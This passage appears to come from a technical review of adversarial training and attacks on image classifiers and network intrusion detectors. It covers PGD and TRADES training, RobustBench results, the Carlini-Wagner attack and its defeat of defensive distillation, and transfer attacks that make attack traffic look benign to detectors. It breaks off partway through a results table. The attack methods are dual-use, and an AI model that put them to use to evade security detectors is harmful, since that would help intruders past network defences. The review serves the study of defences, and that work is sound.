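Adversarial training actually takes a little less than K + 1 times the computation of ordinary training, because the attack steps don't need gradients for the parameters. As a rule of thumb, a forward pass takes one unit of computation, and a backward pass takes one unit for the gradients that flow back to the input and another for the parameter gradients. An ordinary training step therefore takes three units and an attack step two. With ten attack steps and an update on both the original and the altered images, the total is 26 units, or 8.7 times the computation of an ordinary step. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness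 Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the computation for training with a ten-step attack at nine times that of ordinary training.

### The first PGD-trained networks

Mądry and colleagues first trained a small convolutional network on MNIST digits with ε = 0.3, using 40 PGD steps of size 0.01. With ordinary training, the same network got 99.2% of unaltered digits right but only 6.4% under FGSM. After PGD training, it scored 98.8% on unaltered digits and 95.6% under FGSM. Its accuracy was 93.2% under one run of 40-step PGD but 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts, so a single run can miss successful attacks on about 4% of digits.

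The adversarially trained MNIST network used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, and each of these had a single nonzero weight. Such a filter compares a pixel with a threshold and outputs zero below it. Scanned digits are mostly black and white, so a change of 0.3 rarely pushes a pixel across a well-placed threshold. A network with similar features built in by hand, but no adversarial training, misclassified every test image under PGD attack.

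CIFAR10 photographs have no such shortcut. Training there used seven steps of size 2 within the budget of 8. They trained a narrow network and one with layers ten times wider, each in three ways, with these accuracies:

| Network and training | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Narrow, FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
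| Narrow, PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide, ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide, FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide, PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The FGSM rows show the gradient masking that single-step training can cause. With PGD training, the wider network did better on every test, but it gained most on unaltered images (7.9 points, against 2.1 under 20-step PGD). A network can also be too small for PGD training to work. On MNIST, a network with only two filters in its first layer could learn to classify ordinary digits, but after PGD training it gave every digit the same label.

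Transfer attacks were weaker, as expected without gradient masking. The wide network had 64.2% accuracy on seven-step PGD examples made on an independently trained copy of it, and 86.0% on those made on an ordinarily trained copy.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Defenders who test their own models with PGD may choose its settings badly. AutoAttack, which the Pan and Yao benchmark also uses, is a set of attacks with fixed settings, and an image counts as robust only if every attack fails on it. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the four attacks. Two are forms of Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. One of them raises the cross-entropy loss, and the other aims for specific wrong labels with a loss based on the differences between the network's output scores. FAB searches for the smallest change that alters the label. Square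 Attack uses no gradient, so it can expose gradient masking.

The gap between AutoAttack and ordinary PGD depends on the model and on the loss that PGD maximises. One CIFAR-10 network in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) scores 51.31% under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. For models trained with many-step PGD, Bartoldson and colleagues say the difference is usually about one percentage point if PGD uses a loss from the Carlini-Wagner attack. On Pan's models, FAB and Square Attack found no adversarial examples that the two Auto-PGD attacks had missed.

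RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by their robust accuracy. According to the paper *RobustBench*, the maintainers also accept outsiders' attacks on particular defences, so that new defences don't merely adapt to AutoAttack. Some defences have had much lower accuracy under these attacks. For example, RobustBench lists a network whose accuracy fell from 71.28% under AutoAttack to 64.20% when the attack also used examples from the model that the network was built on.

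On the same leaderboard, the CIFAR10 network of Mądry and colleagues has 44.04% accuracy, compared with the 45.8% they measured with 20-step PGD. So their conjecture that PGD is close to the best gradient attack held up fairly well for their own network. An ordinarily trained network on the leaderboard scores 94.78% on unaltered images and 0.0% under AutoAttack.

### TRADES and robust overfitting

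Mądry's formula trains only on altered images. TRADES, which *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* introduced in 2019, instead has one term for accuracy and one for stability:

> L(θ, x, y) + β · maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) )

The first term is the ordinary loss on the original image. In the second, p(x) is the set of probabilities the network gives to the labels, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ more. A larger β puts more weight on keeping the probabilities stable when the image is altered. If there are two labels and the network gives the true one a probability of 90% on the original image and 60% on the altered one, the ordinary loss is 0.105 and the divergence is 0.226, so the total with β = 5 is 1.24.

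The second term doesn't use the true label, so the attack can't leak it. But the attack now needs a random start, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero at the original image and its gradient there is therefore zero.

On RobustBench, the original TRADES network has a robust accuracy of 53.08%, nine points higher than Mądry's network of the same architecture. Its accuracy on unaltered images is lower (84.92% against 87.14%), and its perturbation budget was slightly smaller, at 7.9/255.

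This gain may not come entirely from the new loss. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, by Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), showed that the length of training also matters a great deal. During PGD training, robust accuracy on test images rises and then declines, even as the loss on the adversarial training images keeps falling. They called this robust overfitting. It develops more slowly than the catastrophic overfitting of FGSM training, and it happens even though the attack stays strong. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) count it among the problems of methods based on the min-max formula.

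The remedy is early stopping. Rice and colleagues found that it let plain PGD training match most of the improvements others had reported since Mądry. Their network on RobustBench scores 53.42%, about the same as the TRADES network, but it is larger. A common way to choose which version of a network to keep is to set aside 1,024 training images and test the network on them with 40-step PGD after every epoch, as Wu, Song and colleagues describe in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*.

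### Synthetic data

Robust overfitting suggests that the training set is too small, and the biggest gains in robustness since 2020 have come from enlarging it. CIFAR10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers now use diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, to make tens or hundreds of millions more.

Wu and colleagues varied the share of generated images while training a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of small patches. They had 50 million generated images to draw from, and measured robust accuracy with 40-step PGD:

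| Share of generated images | Unaltered accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| All | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Generated images improved both kinds of accuracy, and the real ones added little. The gain over the first row is probably larger than it would be for other networks, because vision transformers overfit easily on small datasets and Wu and colleagues never used early stopping. With enough generated images, skipping early stopping did no obvious harm, since their networks kept improving as they extended training from 2,000 to 6,000 epochs.

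The extra data also changed the effect of β. When Wu and colleagues raised it from 2 to 6, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 95.21% to 93.07%, as the TRADES formula would suggest. But accuracy under AutoAttack peaked at 71.31% with β = 3, then fell to 70.69% at β = 6. Earlier work on WideResNets, the convolutional networks that dominate the leaderboard, found that β = 5 worked best, so the best setting doesn't carry over between architectures.

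### Scaling laws and their limit

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far more data and larger networks could take PGD training. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on datasets of 5 million to 100 million generated images, using TRADES and ten-step PGD, and fitted a formula to the results:

> loss = A/N^a + B/D^b + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants to fit. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. Poor synthetic images make B and E larger, so the team also fitted how these two depend on image quality. The resulting formula predicted losses well on two datasets they had left out of the fit.

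According to the formula, the network and the dataset should grow at nearly the same rate when the images are high-quality. For ten times the computation, the best choice is a network about 3.0 times as large and 3.3 times as many images. The previous record holder was too large a network trained on too few images. With the same training computation, a network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the previous record holder, which had 267 million parameters. The study's largest network, trained on 500 million samples, reached 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on unaltered images.

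The formula also predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR10 levels off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images and unlimited computation. Approaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, compared with just over 10²¹ for their best network. These predictions extrapolate across nine orders of magnitude from one family of networks, so the exact figures are not very reliable, but the experiments already show diminishing returns.

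To find out where the last 10% comes from, the team examined the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three team members and GPT-4 labelled the altered versions. Assuming people would label all the other altered images correctly, average human accuracy on the full test set is 90.46%. The team judged that 727 of the 2,629 images no longer clearly showed the original class. For 39% of these, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network, because the attack had turned, for example, a picture of one animal into a passable picture of another.

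If so, a budget of 8/255 is too large for some of these tiny images, and the benchmark counts a classifier's answer as wrong when it matches what the image now shows. Removing the 727 images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the human estimate to 96.46%. That estimate comes from three people on the research team, a small and not very independent sample. But the network still scores 17 points below them without the invalid images, so those images explain only part of the gap.

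### The best current results

*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* put the best CIFAR-10 result at 71%, up from Mądry's 44% six years earlier. Progress has since slowed, and Bartoldson's network, published some months after that paper, was still first on the leaderboard in April 2026 with 73.71%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranked it first in June.

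The second-place network has a higher AutoAttack score, 75.28%. It adds an operation called MeanSparse to Bartoldson's network to suppress small variations in its internal signals, but such an operation can also hide the gradient. When evaluators ran Auto-PGD with a smooth substitute for MeanSparse on the backward pass, accuracy fell to 73.10%, lower than that of Bartoldson's original network.

In 2025, Wu and colleagues reported a better result that the leaderboard does not include. Their large vision transformer reached 74.97% under AutoAttack and 95.76% on unaltered images. Nobody on the leaderboard has shown an adaptive attack against it, but there is less reason to suspect masking than with MeanSparse, because the architecture and PGD training are ordinary. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, they reached 44.07%, compared with 42.66% for the RobustBench leader.

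ImageNet tests usually use half the budget, 4/255, because the images are larger and harder to classify. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) reached 50.2% accuracy under AutoAttack with a fairly small network of 28.6 million parameters. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected 30 ImageNet models from RobustBench, and they average 46.69%. But most of the evidence on what makes PGD training work comes from CIFAR10, where a full experiment takes little enough compute to repeat.

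### What PGD training costs

Adversarial training takes considerable computation even for small images. Wu and colleagues trained their best network for 10,000 epochs. If an epoch is 50,000 images, as is usual for CIFAR10, that is about 43 hours at the speed they report on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips. Wang (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, names the attacks made during training as the main obstacle to larger models and datasets. On ImageNet, researchers often save computation by using fewer attack steps. For example, the four robust networks in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) were trained with only three-step PGD.

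PGD training also tends to lower accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel compared 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary models. The last column gives the average difference from an ordinary model of the same or a similar architecture:

| Dataset and budget | Unaltered accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Difference in unaltered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −7.59 points |
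| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −3.50 points |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −17.47 points |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −8.52 points |

About half of the comparisons are between models with similar rather than identical architectures. With only the exact matches, the difference is smaller on CIFAR-100, at 13.96 points, and the differences on CIFAR-10 are slightly larger. The averages also cover models from 2018 to 2024, and recent ones do better. Wu's transformer classifies unaltered CIFAR-10 images more accurately than the ordinary network on the leaderboard, but it was trained with millions of generated images, and an ordinary transformer trained with the same data might well score higher.

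Adversarial training mostly protects against the norm and budget used in training. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues lost accuracy sharply once ε went a little above 0.3. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that adversarial training works well in practice "at least" against the kind of perturbation used to train the model. Training under one norm can leave out perturbations that another allows. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, an L-infinity budget of 8/255 limits the change in each value to about 0.03, while an L2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change a single value by 0.5. But changing every value by 8/255, as the L-infinity budget allows, gives an L2 length of 1.74, well over the L2 budget. *Auto-ART* (2026), which also tests ten L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 models with L1 and L2 attacks, argues that tests in a single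 norm hide the worst failures.

Mądry and colleagues found that their MNIST network kept good accuracy under PGD with an L2 budget as large as 4.5. But that network relies on thresholds, and below a threshold the gradient is zero, much as it is between the splits of a decision tree. PGD may therefore have missed many L2 adversarial examples, and the network's true accuracy could be far lower than the measured accuracy.

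## The Carlini-Wagner attack and its use in training

The Carlini-Wagner (C&W) attack looks for the smallest change to an input that makes the model misclassify it, so it is useful for measuring how close the nearest adversarial example is. FGSM, BIM and PGD instead set a fixed limit on the size of the change. Researchers mostly use C&W to test defences. Training on it is harder because a full run takes thousands of steps per input.

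### The L2 attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe one version of the attack for each of the L0, L2 and L-infinity norms. In the L2 version, the attacker picks a wrong class t and minimises

> ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

Here ‖δ‖ is the L2 length of the change, f is a loss that falls as the network comes closer to choosing t, and the constant c sets how heavily f is weighted relative to the length.

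The loss f uses the logits, the raw scores that a network computes for each class before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. If Zᵢ is the logit of class i, then

> f = max( (largest Zᵢ with i ≠ t) − Z_t, −κ )

This is called the margin loss. Suppose the three logits are 5, 2 and 1 and the attacker wants the network to choose the third class. The largest other logit is 5, so f = 5 − 1 = 4. Later in the search the logits might be 3.0, 1.5 and 3.4. The difference is now 3.0 − 3.4 = −0.4, so the network chooses the third class.

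The confidence parameter κ sets how far the third class must lead before f stops falling. With κ = 0, f can't go below zero, so once it reaches zero the search only shortens the change. With κ = 2, f keeps falling until the third class leads by 2, which gives a longer change and a more confident mistake. An attacker who will accept any wrong class can use the true class's logit minus the largest other logit, with the same floor.

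Earlier attacks of this kind used cross-entropy in place of the margin loss f. Carlini and Wagner compared seven loss functions on MNIST and found that attacks using cross-entropy needed changes about 25% larger than those using the margin loss to reach a randomly chosen class. The cross-entropy gradient averaged about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, so a value of c large enough to start the search is about half a million times too large by the end. The margin loss is computed from the logits, which change almost linearly between the two images, so a single c can work throughout the search.

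The attack still has to find that c. For example, suppose one feature changes by δ and the margin loss is 2 − 10δ until it reaches zero at δ = 0.2. With c = 0.02, the total δ² + c · f is lowest at δ = 0.1, where the margin loss is still 1, so the attack fails. Any c of 0.04 or more moves the minimum to the boundary at 0.2. In a real network, a c far above this threshold makes the first steps favour reducing the loss over keeping the change small, and the optimisation ends at a larger change than necessary. The attack therefore runs a binary search, raising c after a failure and lowering it after a success.

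Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. Clipping them after each step interferes with optimisers that use momentum, such as Adam, so Carlini and Wagner replace each pixel with a new variable w:

> x + δ = ½ (tanh(w) + 1)

Because tanh(w) always lies between −1 and 1, the pixel value (tanh(w) + 1)/2 is valid for every w. For example, w = 0 gives 0.5 and w = 2 gives 0.98. In their comparison of loss functions, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c for each image and ran 10,000 Adam steps for each value.

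### The L0 and L-infinity versions

The L0 norm has no useful gradient, so the L0 version works by elimination. It runs the L2 attack, finds the pixel whose change does least to lower the margin loss, and permanently resets that pixel to its original value. It then repeats the process on the remaining pixels until the L2 attack fails.

The L-infinity version of the attack penalises each change to the input by the amount it exceeds a threshold. Once all changes are below the threshold, the attack lowers it by 10% and repeats. If the attack penalised the L-infinity norm directly, gradient descent would shrink only the largest change while another grew, and could alternate between the two.

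The C&W attacks improved most on earlier attacks in the L0 and L2 norms. On CIFAR10, with the easiest wrong class as the target, C&W needed an average L2 change of 0.17, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly steps to where a linear approximation of the network would change its label. In the L-infinity norm, both C&W and BIM reached a random target class on every CIFAR10 image, with average changes of 0.013 and 0.014, while FGSM did so on 51% of images. With the easiest target class, BIM needed a smaller L-infinity change on CIFAR10 than C&W (0.0078 against 0.0092), although Carlini and Wagner say that their attacks are never worse than earlier ones.

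### Defensive distillation

Carlini and Wagner designed the attack partly to test defensive distillation, a defence that Papernot and other researchers had recently proposed. It has four steps:

1. Train a network, the teacher, with its logits divided by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax.
2. Record the probabilities that the teacher gives to each training image, such as 80% for a 7 and 20% for a 1.
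3. Train a second network of the same size on these probabilities, with the same T.
4. Use the second network with T = 1.

With T = 100, this cut the success rate of an attack that changes a few pixels at a time from 95% to 0.5%.

The cause was numerical. A network trained with its logits divided by a temperature T = 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger. Suppose they are 400, 100 and 0. At T = 100, the softmax gives probabilities of 94%, 5% and 2%. At T = 1, the second probability is about 10⁻¹³⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, and the gradient of the loss also rounds to zero. FGSM then returns the image unchanged, as it does for a decision tree. The network's logits still vary with the pixels, unlike a tree's output, and an attacker can use them.

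In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) divided the logits by T again during the attack and made two other small changes. The pixel attack then succeeded on 96.4% of digits, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded 86% of the time on an ordinary network, so distillation gave no protection against it.

The full C&W attack succeeded on every image in all three norms. Distillation increased the average L2 change needed to reach a random class from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR10. Carlini and Wagner say distillation adds almost no value. That is a little harsh for CIFAR10, where the distance nearly doubled, but 0.60 is still only about 0.01 per pixel value. The distillation temperature had no clear effect on the distance (a correlation of −0.05), although raising it had made the older attack fail more often.

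Carlini and Wagner also broke defensive distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. They made adversarial examples on an ordinary network and raised κ so that the network misclassified them more confidently. Nearly all the examples transferred to a second ordinary network at κ = 20, and to a distilled network at κ = 40.

One detail remains unexplained. Dividing the logits by T repairs several of the older attacks, but distillation still resisted FGSM after this repair.

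The main evidence for defensive distillation had been that it survived existing attacks, and this turned out to be weak evidence. Carlini and Wagner asked designers of new defences to run a strong attack directly on the defended network, to check that high-confidence adversarial examples from an undefended network don't transfer to it, and to find out why an attack fails. A year later, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated ten methods for detecting adversarial examples by writing new loss functions. C&W remains a common benchmark, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as generally stronger than FGSM but requiring more computation.

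### Why it is awkward for training

C&W is very slow to run inside a training loop. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2019) reports about 54,000 gradient computations for C&W on MNIST and 36,000 on CIFAR10. The PGD attack that Mądry and colleagues used in training on CIFAR10 needs seven. Attacking 1,000 CIFAR10 images with C&W took half an hour on one graphics card. At that speed, attacking all 50,000 training images once would take about 25 hours, and 200 epochs would take almost seven months.

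Using fewer steps makes the attack less accurate. On ImageNet, 100 steps with a fixed c gave changes about twice as long as those from the full attack. A good value of c is also hard to reuse. On MNIST, the best value ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ across images and was often larger for adversarially trained networks.

C&W also solves a different problem from the one in the min-max formula, which is to find the highest loss within the budget. The logistic curve from the first section has its boundary at 0.50. For an input at 0.48 and a budget of 0.10, C&W with κ = 0 stops just past the boundary, where the loss is about 0.69, while PGD continues to 0.58, where the loss is 1.78. If the boundary were 0.30 away from the input, C&W would return an example well outside the budget.

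An example just past the boundary may also stop being adversarial after a small update to the model, which is a particular problem for one-off augmentation. *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) added 50,000 C&W images to the CIFAR-10 training set and retrained the network. The retrained network classified 90.8% of 10,000 held-out C&W images correctly, but a new C&W attack on it succeeded again. *Understanding Deep Learning defenses Against Adversarial Examples Through Visualizations* (2024) reports the same pattern for adversarial training on a fixed set of examples, with about 90% success against known examples and little protection against new ones.

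### Training on the closest adversarial example

*MMA Training* (2018) supports training on the closest adversarial example by relating it to increasing the margin, the distance from an input to the decision boundary. If a fixed ε is larger than the margin, ordinary adversarial training improves only an upper bound on the margin, so the margin itself may not grow. Training at the distance of the closest adversarial example avoids this problem.

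Rony and colleagues replaced C&W with a faster attack, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), to make such training practical. Each step of DDN moves the image along the gradient and then projects the change to a set L2 length. The next length is 5% shorter if the current image fools the network and 5% longer if it doesn't, so DDN doesn't have to search for c. On MNIST, 100 steps of DDN came within 5% of the average distance that C&W found with 54,000 steps.

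They then trained networks on DDN examples, shortening any change longer than a set maximum. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 when the attacker can make an L2 change of at most 0.5:

| Training | C&W | DeepFool | DDN | Best of the three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.2% | 38.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| PGD (Mądry and colleagues) | 57.1% | 64.7% | 56.9% | 56.1% |
| DDN | 67.9% | 69.9% | 68.0% | 67.6% |

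DDN training also protected against C&W and DeepFool, which, like DDN, minimise the L2 change. The 11-point lead over PGD training is weaker evidence for training on the closest adversarial example, because Mądry and colleagues trained their network under an L-infinity budget. Some or all of the lead may come from training and testing the DDN network in the same norm.

The MNIST results also confirm that PGD had overstated the L2 robustness of the network that Mądry and colleagues trained. Under the three attacks together, the network scored 67.3% at a budget of 1.5 and 38.6% at 2.0. Both budgets are far below 4.5, at which the network had seemed robust.

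### The margin loss inside PGD

The usual compromise is to keep PGD's budget and small number of steps but replace cross-entropy with the margin loss. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) writes this loss, which the attack maximises, as the largest wrong-class output minus the true-class output, so any positive value means a misclassification.

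Cross-entropy doesn't have this property, as Robey and colleagues show with an example. Suppose there are ten classes and one perturbation leaves the true class with a probability of 11%, one rival with 9% and the other eight with 10% each. The network still classifies the input correctly, but the loss is 2.21. Another perturbation gives the true class 49% and one rival 51%, which makes the network misclassify the input with a loss of only 0.71. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would choose the first perturbation and miss the adversarial example.

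The margin loss is therefore a sensible choice for testing, but the evidence for training with it is mixed. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) compared the two losses inside PGD training on CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255. The network always minimised cross-entropy, and only the attack changed:

| Loss in the training attack | Unaltered | 40-step PGD with margin loss | Stronger set of attacks |
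|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 84.85% | 53.87% | 50.80% |
| Margin | 85.12% | 54.72% | 48.79% |
| Cross-entropy, extra images | 90.93% | 61.46% | 58.41% |
| Margin, extra images | 90.01% | 61.53% | 55.18% |

Networks trained with the margin loss did slightly better against PGD using the same loss but 2 to 3 points worse against stronger attacks, which is a sign of gradient masking. The drop in robustness was smaller with TRADES.

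Robey and colleagues got better results by running a separate margin attack towards each wrong class and training on the most successful one. With ten steps per attack, accuracy under 40-step PGD peaked at 45.22% and was 45.00% at the end of training. Ordinary PGD training peaked at 45.91% and ended at 39.45%. The method therefore largely prevented robust overfitting, but it was no more accurate than PGD training with early stopping. It also requires nine attacks per image when there are ten classes.

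The margin loss may be more useful in single-step training than in iterative training. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) found this difference based on plots of the loss surface.

### Five attacks on intrusion detectors

Abou Khamis and Matrawy (2020), in *Evaluation of Adversarial Training on Different Types of Neural Networks*, trained separate networks on FGSM, BIM, PGD, C&W and DeepFool examples. Their networks detect intrusions by labelling network traffic records as "attack" or "benign". The study extends *Investigating Resistance of Deep Learning-based IDS against Adversaries using min-max Optimization* (2019), which covered one type of network and one dataset.

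They used two public datasets: UNSW-NB15, with about 117,000 training and 58,000 test records, and NSL-KDD, with about 101,000 and 25,000. They scaled all features to between 0 and 1 and kept only the five most useful. On each dataset they trained a feed-forward network with three hidden layers, a convolutional network, and a recurrent network, which processes its input as a sequence. All six networks scored 96% or 97% on unaltered records.

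The attacker knew the whole model and tried to make attack records look benign. No single attack was the strongest everywhere:

- On UNSW-NB15, BIM and PGD cut the convolutional network's accuracy by almost half, while FGSM, C&W and DeepFool did less damage. DeepFool cut the recurrent network's accuracy by almost 85%, and the other four attacks cut it by about half.
- On NSL-KDD, C&W was the strongest attack overall and cut the recurrent network's accuracy by 90%. FGSM was the weakest.

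The weak C&W results on UNSW-NB15 are surprising because the attack succeeded on every image in Carlini and Wagner's tests, which set no limit on the size of the change. The difference may come from the attack's settings, such as too few steps, rather than from robustness in the detectors.

Abou Khamis and Matrawy then trained 30 more networks, one for each combination of attack, dataset and architecture. They generated adversarial examples for each batch of 32 records and trained on them for ten epochs. When they tested each network on new examples from the attack it had trained on, accuracy rose substantially in most cases. The exceptions were all on UNSW-NB15, where the convolutional network trained on C&W and the recurrent networks trained on C&W and DeepFool were less robust than the networks trained on FGSM, BIM and PGD.

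This ranking fits the idea that examples just past the boundary teach a network less, but the experiment can't establish it. The paper gives no ε and shows the accuracies after training only in a bar chart. It also describes no rule to keep altered records valid as network traffic, although the features include categories, such as the protocol, encoded as numbers. The list of selected features appears to swap the two datasets. Most importantly, each network was tested only against the attack it was trained on, so the study can't show whether training on C&W protects against PGD, or the reverse.

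*A Novel Deep Learning based Model to Defend Network Intrusion Detection System* (2023) reports one detector's accuracy under four attacks after adversarial training: 98.7% under FGSM, 98.68% under PGD, 98.47% under JSMA (which changes a few features at a time), but only 71.56% under C&W. The first three figures are close to the detector's original 98.54% on unaltered records, so those attacks may have been too weak to test it properly.

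The CIFAR-10 results of Rony and colleagues show that PGD training can help against C&W. There is much less evidence on whether training on C&W helps against the other attacks. Rony and colleagues tested their DDN-trained networks only with attacks that minimise the L2 change, leaving out FGSM, BIM and PGD under an L-infinity budget.

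## Gradient attacks carried over to random forests and nearest neighbours in intrusion detection

Random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers have no useful gradient, but an attacker can use a neural network's gradients to craft adversarial examples and then try those examples on the forest or nearest-neighbour classifier. Several studies of intrusion detection attack both kinds of classifier this way, and a few then retrain the classifiers on the examples. The reported accuracies range from nearly perfect to no better than guessing, and much of this spread comes from differences in how the studies ran the attack.

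### From a surrogate to a retrained forest

The usual procedure combines a transfer attack with one-off augmentation:

1. Train the target, such as a random forest, on labelled records of network traffic.
2. Train a neural network, the surrogate, for the same task, usually on the same records.
3. Run FGSM, BIM, PGD or C&W on the surrogate to get altered records.
4. Give the altered records to the forest and measure its accuracy.
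5. Add altered records to the training set with their true labels and fit the forest again. A nearest-neighbour classifier simply stores them.
6. Measure the new model's accuracy on altered records.

Some studies stop after step 4, so they test an attack but not adversarial training.

The one-split tree from the first section shows why the attack can work. Its boundary is in the same place as the logistic curve's, so when FGSM on the curve moves the input to 0.58, the tree mislabels it too.

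The same example shows how the attack can fail. Suppose the tree has a second split at 0.56 and returns to the correct label above it. The tree now classifies the altered input at 0.58 correctly, but every point from 0.50 to 0.56 is still an adversarial example. The surrogate has no boundary at 0.56, so its gradient doesn't indicate that the attack should stop earlier. A real forest has many small regions like this.

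Transfer depends on the two models having similar decision boundaries, as models trained for the same task often do. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) gives an example in which two logistic models learn similar weights from different sets of handwritten 3s and 7s. It is less clear why attacks transfer between different kinds of model. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) calls the reasons unknown, but cites a suggestion that the data lead different models to rely on the same fragile features.

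### Transfer between different kinds of model

In the same paper as their attack on Google's classifier, Papernot and colleagues measured transfer between five kinds of model trained on MNIST: a neural network, a logistic regression, a linear support vector machine, a decision tree and a one-nearest-neighbour classifier. They altered 10,000 test digits to fool each model and tried them on the others. For the network and the logistic regression, they used FGSM with ε = 0.25. For nearest neighbours, they used FGSM on a smoothed version that has a gradient. For the tree, they looked for a nearby leaf with a different label and changed only the pixels tested on the path to it.

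The decision tree was the most vulnerable model, misclassifying between 47.20% and 89.29% of the altered digits, depending on which model was used to make them. For those made using the logistic regression, the figure was 87.42%. The neural network misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27%. Papernot and colleagues also found nearest neighbours fairly resistant to examples made using other kinds of model. A majority vote of all five models still misclassified 44.14% of the examples made using the logistic regression.

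The tree was therefore vulnerable despite having no gradient. But trees did resist examples made on other trees trained on different digits, and Papernot and colleagues suggested that the missing gradient might be why. The size of the changes may also explain this resistance. The tree attack changed a digit by 1.05% on average, measured in the L1 norm, while the attacks on the network and the logistic regression changed it by 11.5%. Moving a few pixels past one tree's thresholds may not affect another tree, whereas FGSM can change every pixel by 0.25 and cross many thresholds at once. The experiment did not test random changes of the same size, so some of the 87.42% may reflect sensitivity to any large change.

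An attacker without the target's training data can build a surrogate by querying the target. Papernot and colleagues started with 100 digits, labelled them with the target, and trained a surrogate on the results. They then moved each digit slightly along the surrogate's gradient, labelled the new digits with the target, and repeated the process. Depending on the variant of the method, the neural surrogates agreed with the nearest-neighbour classifier on 82% to 86% of test digits, but with the decision tree on only 49% to 63%. Logistic surrogates agreed with the tree on 34% to 42%.

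The tree was thus the easiest model to fool, even though it was the hardest to imitate. Large changes can transfer even if the surrogate doesn't match the target everywhere. A closer match should still help, and *Defense Against the Dark Arts* notes that an attacker who trains a surrogate without imitating the target relies partly on luck. Most of the intrusion-detection studies below test that weaker attacker, who trains one surrogate and never queries the target.

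### Results on network traffic

The studies use four public datasets of traffic records. Abou Khamis and Matrawy also used two of them, NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15, in their experiments. CICIDS2017 comes from a simulated company network, and Bot-IoT from a network that includes simulated connected devices.

Haroon and Ali (2023), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training Based Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, report the most complete set of results. They trained a feed-forward network as the surrogate and attacked it with PGD, JSMA and the momentum iterative method (MIM), a variant of PGD that carries part of each step into the next. They then retrained six kinds of classifier on the altered records and tested them with FGSM. Ibraheem, Sanni-Akintunde and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Adversarial Attacks*, also trained on altered records.

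Two other studies only attack the forest. Heydari and Nyarko, in *Evaluating Network Intrusion Detection Models for Enterprise Security* (2025), ran 150 steps of PGD and set the budget as a percentage of each feature's range. Pacheco and Sun, in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), used a feed-forward surrogate and a software library's default settings. Their figures below are drops in accuracy.

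| Study | Data and classifier | Surrogate | Attack and budget | Unaltered | Attacked | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haroon and Ali | NSL-KDD, forest | Neural network | FGSM, budget not stated | 79.7% | 54.3% | 90.0% |
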